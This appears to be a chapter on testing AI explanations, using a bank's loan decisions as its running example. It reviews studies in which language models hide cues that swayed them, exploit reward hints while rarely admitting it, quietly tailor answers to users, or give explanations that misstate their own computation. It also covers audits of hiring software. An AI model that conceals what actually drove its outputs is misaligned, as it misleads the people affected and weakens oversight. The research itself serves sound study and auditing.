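The bank could also have a chatbot explain its decisions. A refused applicant asks why she was turned down and gets a fluent paragraph about her debt. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which produces text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. If the bank used decision trees to refuse her and the chatbot has no access to them, its explanation is a guess.

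Even if the language model made the decision itself, its stated reasons may be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and added the tens. The reply described the way people explain addition in the texts the model learned from, not the computation the researchers had traced.

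Most leading models now also write out some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model predicts its answer partly from this text, so the text can affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the model may still leave out something that influenced it, or give an answer that doesn't follow from what it wrote. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes the reasoning as "still generated content", like the answer.

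### Planting a cue

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they can't simply compare its reasons with the cause. They can add a possible cause of their own and see whether the model mentions it. Suppose our bank has a language model recommend whether to lend, and the bank's rules say that only an applicant's finances count. An auditor could test the model's reasons like this. (The figures are invented.)

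1. She collects 1,000 old applications that the model approves.
2. She submits each one again with an extra line, in which the branch manager recommends refusal.
3. She keeps the cases in which the model now refuses. There are 240.
4. She reads the reasoning in those 240 cases. In 90 of them the model gives the manager's note as a reason. In the other 150 it blames debt or income.

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning cites the cue ÷ all changed answers = 90 ÷ 240 = 37.5%

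Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so she should also resubmit the applications without the note. If 30 approvals turn into refusals anyway, the note probably caused only about 210 of the 240 changes, and the rate rises to 90 ÷ 210, or 43 per cent.

The rate leaves out how often the model follows the cue. Suppose the note changes only 20 of a second model's 1,000 decisions, and the model cites it in two of them. Its faithfulness rate is 10 per cent, much worse than the first model's. But it followed the note without disclosing it in only 18 cases, compared with 150 for the first model. An auditor choosing between the two models needs both the faithfulness rate and the number of undisclosed cases.

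The first three steps are much like the paired test for incoherent decisions and show whether the note affects the model's answer. The fourth shows whether someone who read the model's reasons would learn about that effect.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the model example questions whose correct answer was always option A, followed by a question with a different correct answer. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. On 13 kinds of reasoning problem, these cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

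Turpin and colleagues also asked models to choose between two people when the evidence didn't clearly point to either. The models tended to pick the person a stereotype suggested and to cite whichever details supported that choice. This result should worry a lender more than the one about option A.

Those early models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen used six kinds of hint to test two models that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When Chen's team trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models learned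 to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

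The results depended on the hint and on how Young scored the reasoning. His main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His second method first searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", and passed it to three other models only if the search found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the main method | Acknowledged, by the second method |
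|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods' results differ most for the professor, presumably because a model can mention the professor's view and then argue for the answer as if that view had made no difference. The ranking also depends on the method, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B coming first of the 12 by the second method and seventh by the main one. If a company advertises that its model's reasoning is "97 per cent faithful", an auditor should ask what the company counted as an acknowledgement.

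### Whether faithfulness has improved

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in 2025 and 74.8 per cent in Young's test, although it was nominally the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model may have been updated in between. If a score can nearly double for such reasons, progress cannot be measured by comparing a new study with an old one.

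Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and they suggest some improvement. The newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than R1, and the newer Qwen model scored 12 points higher than its predecessor. Both also did better by the second method. But these are only two pairs of models, and the hints were blunt.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 downloadable models with subtler cues. They asked the models for advice on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's views. This information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that fetches emails. Sometimes it stated the user's preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model took no firm position without the information.

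Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the information arrived. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. For all 15 models, the reasoning included this decision less often both when the information came through a tool and when the model had to infer the preference. Undisclosed tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with a tool than with a message from the user, depending on the model.

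A bank's assistant would get much of its information through tools that read customer files and old emails, so these results may be a better guide to its behaviour than results from quiz questions. Good results in one test don't guarantee good results in the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest score by Young's main method, but Gema and colleagues found that it often followed the user's preference and seldom disclosed this.

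Telling a model to be candid does not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute all relevant information to its source, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed tailoring to user messages became more common. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models instructed to report hints also report hints that do not exist. A bank that adds "always give your real reasons" to its chatbot's instructions may get more disclosures that are no more accurate.

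### What users are shown

Companies have been showing developers less of this reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Anthropic's newest models return a summary only if the developer asks for it, and no setting reveals the full reasoning. Anthropic says that a different model writes the summary, and that the newest models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer if asked. It says it summarises the reasoning partly to prevent misuse.

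Google and OpenAI have similar arrangements. Developers can turn on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. OpenAI provides the raw reasoning of its downloadable gpt-oss models. It does not provide the raw reasoning of the models it runs on its own servers, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, but developers can ask for a summary.

Each step can lose information. The reasoning may omit a cause, the summary may omit part of the reasoning, and the bank that built the chatbot may show its customers only the answer. Using a rough count of keywords, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases the hint appeared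 in the reasoning but not in the answer, and that in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. A refused applicant who sees only the chatbot's answer therefore sees the less informative part.

Hiding the full reasoning also limits who can test it. Young and Gema's team both used downloadable models, whose reasoning they could read. Outsiders who test a leading commercial model see at most a summary, and if the summary doesn't mention the cue, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

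### When displayed reasoning becomes ethics washing

Companies differ in how much they claim for this text. When Anthropic first displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, in February 2025, it warned that it did not know whether the text accurately reflected what was happening in the model. Its researchers published their unflattering results a few weeks later. In a report published with a newer model, Anthropic has since acknowledged that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

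Google makes a stronger claim. It advises developers who get a disappointing answer to read the model's thought summary, where they "can see how it broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". The page includes no warning that the summary may omit something that shaped the conclusion. The advice overstates what a summary can show, but calling it ethics washing would be a stretch. Google is helping developers debug, and they can test whether a change works. It isn't using the summaries to assure anyone that its models are fair.

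Our bank would be ethics washing if it showed the same summary to refused applicants under the heading "How we reached your decision". Applicants would think the summary gave the cause of the decision and would rely on it when deciding whether to complain, but the bank would have no evidence that it was true. Publishing the summaries in a report on responsible AI would be just as bad if the bank had never run a cue test or had ignored the results. Using a model with a poor score is not ethics washing if the bank publishes the score and makes no claims that the score contradicts.

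A more accurate heading would be "Notes the assistant wrote while preparing its answer", followed by a warning that the notes may omit things that affected the result. But changing the heading and adding a warning would not fulfil a promise to give applicants the reasons for their refusal. The bank would have to get those reasons another way. For example, it could make the decision with a points table and have the chatbot put the points into plain words. An auditor could then compare the chatbot's words with the table.

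### In defence of imperfect reasoning

The cue test may make models look worse than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model carries out a huge number of steps at once, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. They gave models problems that required several steps of reasoning and found that, in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the cue test were faithful by other measures. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed to use more computation to answer.

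Some other measures change the model's written reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't rely on that reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 and found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) attributes much of this variation to difficulty, since a model may depend on its written steps for a hard question but not for an easy one.

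A chain of thought can pass this kind of test and fail the cue test. Suppose the branch manager's note leads our bank's model to write a harsh paragraph about the applicant's debt, and the model refuses the application because of that paragraph. Altering the paragraph would change the answer, so the chain of thought passes this test, but it fails the cue test if it doesn't mention the note. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make an explanation false, and an engineer might be content with this one. But an incomplete explanation can be as useless to the applicant as a false one, because the applicant would want to know about the note.

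OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker defend reasoning text differently, arguing that it can help people spot misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it is refusing someone because of her postcode, the bank has good reason to investigate, even if the model left out other reasons. But if the text doesn't mention her postcode, the bank can't conclude that it played no part in the decision.

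How much a model's written reasoning helps probably depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. In his own results, too, models mentioned a stolen answer key more readily than a professor's opinion. Reading the reasoning may work better for detecting flagrant violations than subtle influences such as a manager's preference.

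Gema and colleagues measured how much a model's reasoning helps to detect quiet influence. They had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers tailored to the user's preference, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could see the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user's message, and brought no detectable improvement when the preference came through a tool. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more, between 0.020 and 0.027.

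### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare texts. Interpretability researchers instead examine the numbers inside a model while it works, which is how the Anthropic team found that the model's account of adding 36 and 59 was false. The same team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a cosine problem too hard for it and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation ending in 4 and gave no sign that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. The trace of its internal computation showed that it had done so, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

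These methods can also test whether a suspected factor affected a decision. If researchers find an internal pattern that represents an applicant's postcode, they can suppress it and see whether the decision changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the postcode affected the decision, even if the model's explanation didn't include it.

Interpretability methods can't yet be used to certify that a model's stated reasons are complete. The study that traced the cosine problem used a simplified copy of the model that only partly matched the original. It gave the researchers a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. A loan file may run to thousands of words, and a bank may decide hundreds of applications a day. Suppressing a pattern tests only for causes that someone has thought to look for, and failing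 to find a pattern for the postcode does not prove that the model ignores it.

The researcher also needs access to the model's weights. Anyone can get these for a downloadable model, but for most leading commercial models only the company and people it authorizes have access. For now, an auditor who suspects that our bank's language model uses postcodes would learn more by changing the postcode in a few hundred applications than by reading the reasons the model gives or waiting for someone to trace its computation.

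## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who receives it

A refusal letter can give the true reason for a decision and still not help the applicant, a problem called means–ends decoupling. This is easy to overlook because people often respond to being given a reason, regardless of its content.

### Reasons with nothing in them

The best-known evidence comes from a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe how researchers approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more. These are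 the shares who agreed:

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Popular accounts tend to cite only the small favours, where the empty reason worked as well as the real one. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that each of those figures comes from only 15 or 16 people. When small and large favours are combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason and 50 per cent with an empty one. The standard error of that 12.5-point difference is about 11 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Folkes made similar requests at copying machines for *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and could not reproduce the result, though she had changed the wording. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful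 and sometimes not.

A refused loan is more like the large favour, so an applicant may well notice that "you did not meet our lending criteria" gives her no information. Someone using a free app has less reason to pay attention. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, using a mock-up of a nutrition app that recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

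Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other groups. The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in IT, so these numbers are only suggestive. Eiband and colleagues conclude that tests should compare a real explanation with a placebo as well as with none, because a benefit might come merely from receiving something that looks like a reason.

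Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether explanations helped people learn to solve chess puzzles. About 100 online workers practised with a program that corrected their mistakes. One group saw only the recommended move. Another also read a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read an explanation they could apply to other puzzles, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and solutions that took fewer moves and less time scored higher.

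People given useful explanations scored 0.129 on average on the test, compared with 0.102 for those given placebos and 0.110 for those given no explanation. Only the gap between useful and placebo explanations was statistically significant. The researchers had discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. The three groups reported about the same satisfaction, so the survey alone would not have shown that the useful explanations worked better than the placebos.

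Bad explanations don't always increase people's trust in a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. Fewer people followed the system when it gave bogus explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation can therefore raise or lower people's opinion of a system regardless of how well the system works.

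### False explanations that persuade

Language models can write wrong explanations that sound much better than a placebo. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. For 289 participants, the verdict was only "true" or "false". The other 300 also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half the verdicts were wrong.

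An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to be misled. Explanations whose reasons did not support their conclusion were less convincing for false headlines.

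False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because an honest verdict often matches what people already think. The researchers had also selected the better explanations from GPT-3's output. A loan applicant may be harder to fool, because she knows far more about her own debts than most people know about a headline.

Newer experiments disagree about how much harm such explanations do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses this measure:

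false trust = wrong answers that people judged correct ÷ all answers that people judged correct

Participants judged more answers to be correct when they saw a model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase participants' reliance on wrong answers. These participants often used the evidence to recognize when a persuasive explanation was misleading.

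Access to evidence may account for the difference. If so, our bank should print the debt figure it used and its source, because an applicant can compare the figure with her own bank statements.

### Who gets the explanations

Explanations can't help people who never see them. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations, many of them members of the Partnership on AI. Where organisations used explanation methods, the main users were engineers looking for faults in their own models. Of the paper's eight examples, five served engineers, three served other staff, such as loan officers, and none served the people the decisions were about. One interviewee said senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and the researchers add that it sometimes became a checkbox.

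The organisations had some good reasons for keeping explanations internal. The explanations often conflicted with what experts knew, some took too long to compute, and some could have leaked private data. The Partnership on AI concluded that the methods needed to improve before they could help the public.

These interviews are seven years old. Companies have since built chatbots that show reasoning summaries to the general public, so many more people now see something that looks like an explanation. Whether they benefit is less clear. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) said that judging the quality and effectiveness of explanations was one of their main difficulties.

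Developers who try to write for the public often fail. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, gave 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked with software or data, a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Each had about eight hours to write a general guide to the system and an explanation of a single diagnosis, following a policy that required plain language. The researchers judged that readers would need to know about machine learning to understand about 88 per cent of the documents. One student listed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the photograph. Only four explanations of a diagnosis met the policy's American eighth-grade reading level.

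In the first experiment, 124 students assessed their own compliance, and many said they had complied when they plainly hadn't. In the second, the other 70 were graded on compliance. They met more of the policy's requirements than the first group and said more about how people would use the system, but their explanations were about as hard to understand. A regulator who enforces an explanation policy by checking for required items might also get explanations that include more of those items but are about as hard to understand.

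The students probably had no access to doctors or patients, which a company's developers might have. The researchers also judged what patients would understand without testing this on patients. Still, the better explanations suggest what to aim for. One told the patient that she had a serious condition that could cause blindness, and that she should urgently see an eye specialist.

### Researchers make promises too

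Many papers on explanation methods promise ethical benefits, and an auditor should examine these promises as carefully as a company's. For *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) searched a database of academic papers for work on both explainable AI and ethics. They found 410 papers, removed the irrelevant ones, and classified 77 by how seriously they dealt with ethics. Twenty-nine mentioned it in passing and another 21 discussed principles such as fairness without analysing them, which together is 65 per cent of the 77. Only six thoroughly integrated ethical analysis into the design of a tool.

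The superficial papers typically mentioned ethics only in the abstract or introduction, as a motive for the work. Three doctoral students classified the papers, and another team might have classified some differently. A paper on computing Shapley values faster also doesn't need to discuss moral philosophy. But if its abstract says the method will make lending accountable, readers can fairly ask whether anyone has used it to challenge a loan decision.

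In the chess study, people who read placebo explanations were no more satisfied than people who got no explanation. The researchers acknowledge this in the body of the paper, but they write in the abstract that most explanations, whatever their quality, will increase users' satisfaction, so it helps to read past the abstract.

### When an explanation is useful at all

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value. His argument depends on whether anyone can check the system's output independently. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so the doctor has no ethical need to know which features of the mole the software used. Robbins accepts that explanations can still be valuable to researchers, who might learn something about skin cancer from those features.

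No such test can show that a job candidate was the best one available, and Robbins groups loan refusals with hiring decisions. In these cases people need to judge the actual reasons for the decision, but a post-hoc method supplies only a rough approximation, which nobody can check against those reasons. He compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. A loan model might also use a combination of inputs that acts as a proxy for race without anyone recognising it. Like Rudin, Robbins concludes that people who need reasons should avoid black-box models.

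The mole example is weaker than it looks, because a doctor is unlikely to order a biopsy of a mole that the software has cleared. Robbins also focuses mainly on the person who accepts or rejects the system's output, such as a loan officer. A refused applicant can check some things the officer can't, such as the bank's figure for her debt. She can also test the bank's advice by following it and applying again, as Alice did. Robbins's argument is much stronger for discrimination, which Alice's letter didn't mention.

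### A measure for each purpose

An explanation can serve one purpose and fail at another, so the auditor should ask the company to name the explanation's purpose before she collects any data. She can then choose a measure that fits that purpose.

| Purpose | What to measure | What not to accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the decision | How many people can say what counted most against them | How many say the letter was clear |
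| Contest it | How many refusals people get overturned, out of everyone refused | How many people appeal |
| Change the outcome | How many get a loan within a year | How many letters contain advice |
| Detect an error | How many find a mistake that the auditor has planted | How many say they checked |

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured error detection by putting plausible false statements into a chatbot's answers and checking how far these influenced the work participants handed in. An auditor could give volunteers an imaginary applicant's file and a refusal letter that misstates the applicant's debt, then count how many notice. She shouldn't plant mistakes in a real person's application.

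A test of explanations for loan officers should count the wrong recommendations they accept as well as their rate of false trust. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations without explanations and accepts 60, of which 9 are wrong. With explanations, he accepts 80, of which 12 are wrong. His rate of false trust is the same, because 15 per cent of the recommendations he accepts are wrong in both cases, but he accepts three more wrong recommendations with explanations.

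Whatever she measures, she needs a comparison group that receives an empty explanation, and she should assign applicants to the groups at random. If applicants could choose, the more determined ones might ask for the detailed letter, and they would probably do better with any letter.

### A thousand refused applicants

Suppose our bank has always written "we refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria". It now plans a letter that names the main reason and a change that would have led to approval. Before its new promise takes effect, it sends the new letter to 500 of the next 1,000 people it refuses, chosen at random, and the old one to the other 500. A year later the auditor has these results. (All the figures are invented.)

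| | New letter | Old letter | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the main reason and how to correct a mistake | 310 (62%) | 60 (12%) | 50 | 45 to 55 |
| Won an appeal | 24 (4.8%) | 21 (4.2%) | 0.6 | −2.0 to 3.2 |
| Got a loan within a year | 114 (22.8%) | 44 (8.8%) | 14 | 9.6 to 18.4 |
| Were satisfied with the letter | 290 (58%) | 280 (56%) | 2 | −4 to 8 |

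If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

If the interval includes zero, as it does for appeals and satisfaction, the letters may have made no difference.

The new letter is much easier to understand than the old one, but it still falls short of the 80 per cent that the clarity clause in the rewritten pledge required. Comparing the letter with a placebo shows whether it helps, but the bank also has to meet the standard it promised.

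The table counts successful appeals out of all 500 people in each group because the success rate among those who appealed would exaggerate the new letter's effect on wrong decisions. After the old letter, 60 people appealed and 21 won (35 per cent). After the new letter, 40 appealed and 24 won (60 per cent). The bank might prefer to announce that its explanations had nearly doubled the success rate of appeals, but the main change is that fewer people with weak cases appealed. This saves those people trouble but does not correct many more wrong decisions.

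The bank had promised explanations so that applicants could understand and challenge its decisions, but this trial gives no good evidence that the letter helps them challenge those decisions. The sample may be too small, since the auditor would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 4.2 to 6.2 per cent. Or the appeals office may be at fault, if its staff never read the explanations. The auditor could check this by sitting in on some appeals.

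The letter did help people get loans. Of those who received it, 130 made the recommended change and applied again; the bank accepted 104 of them (80 per cent) and refused 26. Ten others got a loan without making the change. The bank may have changed its model before the 26 reapplied, or their circumstances may have got worse in some other way. An auditor should ask about each refusal, because someone who spends a year paying off a debt on the bank's advice has relied on it heavily. The bank could promise to approve applicants who follow its advice within a year, provided nothing else in their file gets worse.

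This trial would be wrong if the law or the bank's promises already entitled applicants to reasons. In that case, the auditor could compare two informative letters and test the empty letter on volunteers.

### Satisfaction and trust

Companies like to measure satisfaction because surveys are cheap and quick. In the invented trial, satisfaction barely differs between two letters with very different effects, much as it did in the chess experiment. A refused applicant may also be unhappy with any letter, since she wanted a loan. A letter that reveals the bank has the wrong figure for her debt may make her angrier than a vague one but help her far more.

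Trust is an even worse target, because it can rise when it ought to fall. People in the headline experiment moved towards the system's verdict when it was wrong, and moved further when it came with an explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) points out that what people say about trust may also differ from what they do. A better measure is how much more often people accept the system's right answers than its wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates equally, it has made people more compliant but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

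Survey answers still have some use. If applicants say that a letter was insulting or that they stopped reading it halfway through, the bank should change it.

### Reasons owed out of respect

Some philosophers would say that people are owed explanations whether or not tests show a benefit. Nannini and colleagues describe a Kantian view that people are entitled to truthful explanations because they are autonomous, whatever the consequences. They also cite an argument that explanation is a duty of reciprocity, because people who make decisions about one another owe each other reasons. A court gives reasons even to a defendant who has no further appeal, and few people would call those reasons pointless because they can't change the sentence.

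This is a good objection to judging explanations only by appeals won or loans granted. Even if our bank's letters led to no extra loans, the bank would still owe applicants the truth about why it refused them. But a respectful letter must also be understandable, because giving someone a reason means putting it in a form she can follow. The comprehension test therefore still applies, and a placebo fails it even if it is polite. If the bank promises that applicants will be able to challenge its decisions, it also can't excuse disappointing results by saying that it only meant to be respectful.

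Telling developers to respect people isn't enough either. In the first experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some students read that the policy's purpose was to preserve the dignity of individuals, while others read a different purpose or none. The researchers found no difference in the students' explanations. Asking recipients what they want to know might help more. The same researchers report that recipients tend not to want technical detail and would rather know that a model was involved, what data it used, and whether an independent auditor has examined the model.

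## Getting independent access and proof

A bank's refusal letter may say that an independent auditor has examined its model when she has only read fifty such letters, and the applicant may wrongly assume that she inspected the model itself. She could only establish what the bank's access allowed, and her credibility depends on who hired her and on what terms.

### What each kind of access can establish

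An auditor of our bank might have four kinds of access.

| What the auditor has | What she can establish | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and letters | That a stated rule is false, or that near-identical applicants got different answers | Why they did, or that any one letter is true |
| The explanation procedure, rerun on the bank's computers | That the letters came from the procedure the bank declared | Whether the bank tried other procedures first |
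| The model and its data | How often the model errs, whom it approves, and what happens when she changes a postcode | Whether the branches use this model |
| Internal records and staff | What the bank knew, which alternatives it rejected, how often loan officers overrule the model | Anything that nobody wrote down or will discuss |

Some kinds of access are much more useful together. Suppose the bank gives the auditor a model that ignores postcodes, while its branches use an older one that doesn't. Her tests on the model will find nothing wrong. But if she collects applications and decision letters from a few hundred past applicants and runs the applications through the model, some of its decisions won't match the letters.

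Only the internal records can show what the bank knew. If the head of lending read a memo about the missing postcodes and did not change the letters, no test of the model will reveal it.

How much access the auditor needs depends on what the bank claims. If it claims only that its letters follow a deposited explanation specification, she can check that by rerunning the procedure. If it claims that its lending is fair, she needs the model and data. If it claims that it fixes the problems it finds, she needs the records.

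### Conditions for a real audit

An auditor with full access can still produce a worthless report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants readers to know who did the work, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they excluded. These are good questions, although her company sells assessments of AI systems and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

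The first condition is that the auditor has little to lose by annoying the bank. She shouldn't have helped design the letters, and she should disclose any other business she does with the bank. If the bank chooses and pays her, it should at least have to explain publicly any decision to replace her.

An audit has to cover everything the company says was audited. If an auditor checks only whether a bank's letters arrive on time, the bank can't describe its explanations as audited, however well she does the check. She also needs the right to publish her findings, including those the bank dislikes, with narrow exceptions for details such as fraud checks.

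She and the bank should agree beforehand on a result that would count as failure, such as fewer than 380 correct letters out of 400, the threshold in the rewritten pledge. Someone has to return after a few months to check whether the bank fixed what she found.

### HireVue's announcement

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded interviews, had problems over the scope of an audit. In January 2021 it announced the results of the audit, conducted by ORCAA, a firm founded by mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and quoted the audit's finding that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

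ORCAA had examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the report and concluded that it did not support a claim about HireVue's assessments in general. For example, the report did not cover the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn much of the criticism. Readers also had to accept restrictions on using the report before they could see it.

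HireVue responded to criticism of its face analysis by announcing that it was dropping the feature. It said its own research had found that images added little to what applicants' words already revealed, and its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told *Wired* that the benefit to customers wasn't worth the concern. That is a good reason to drop a feature, but the auditors had still examined only part of the product, and a customer who read only the announcement could easily have thought the auditors had cleared all of it.

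### New York City's audit law

HireVue volunteered for its audit, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system.

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It must also tell them how to ask for an alternative, though the city's rules don't oblige it to provide one. Fines are up to 500 dollars for a first violation and up to 1,500 for repeated ones.

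The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

Her main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

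Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men (40 per cent) and 150 of 500 women (30 per cent). The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.75, or even 0.3, complies with it and can keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that amendments in force in Illinois since January 2026 require notice and prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

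*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

### What 391 employers had published

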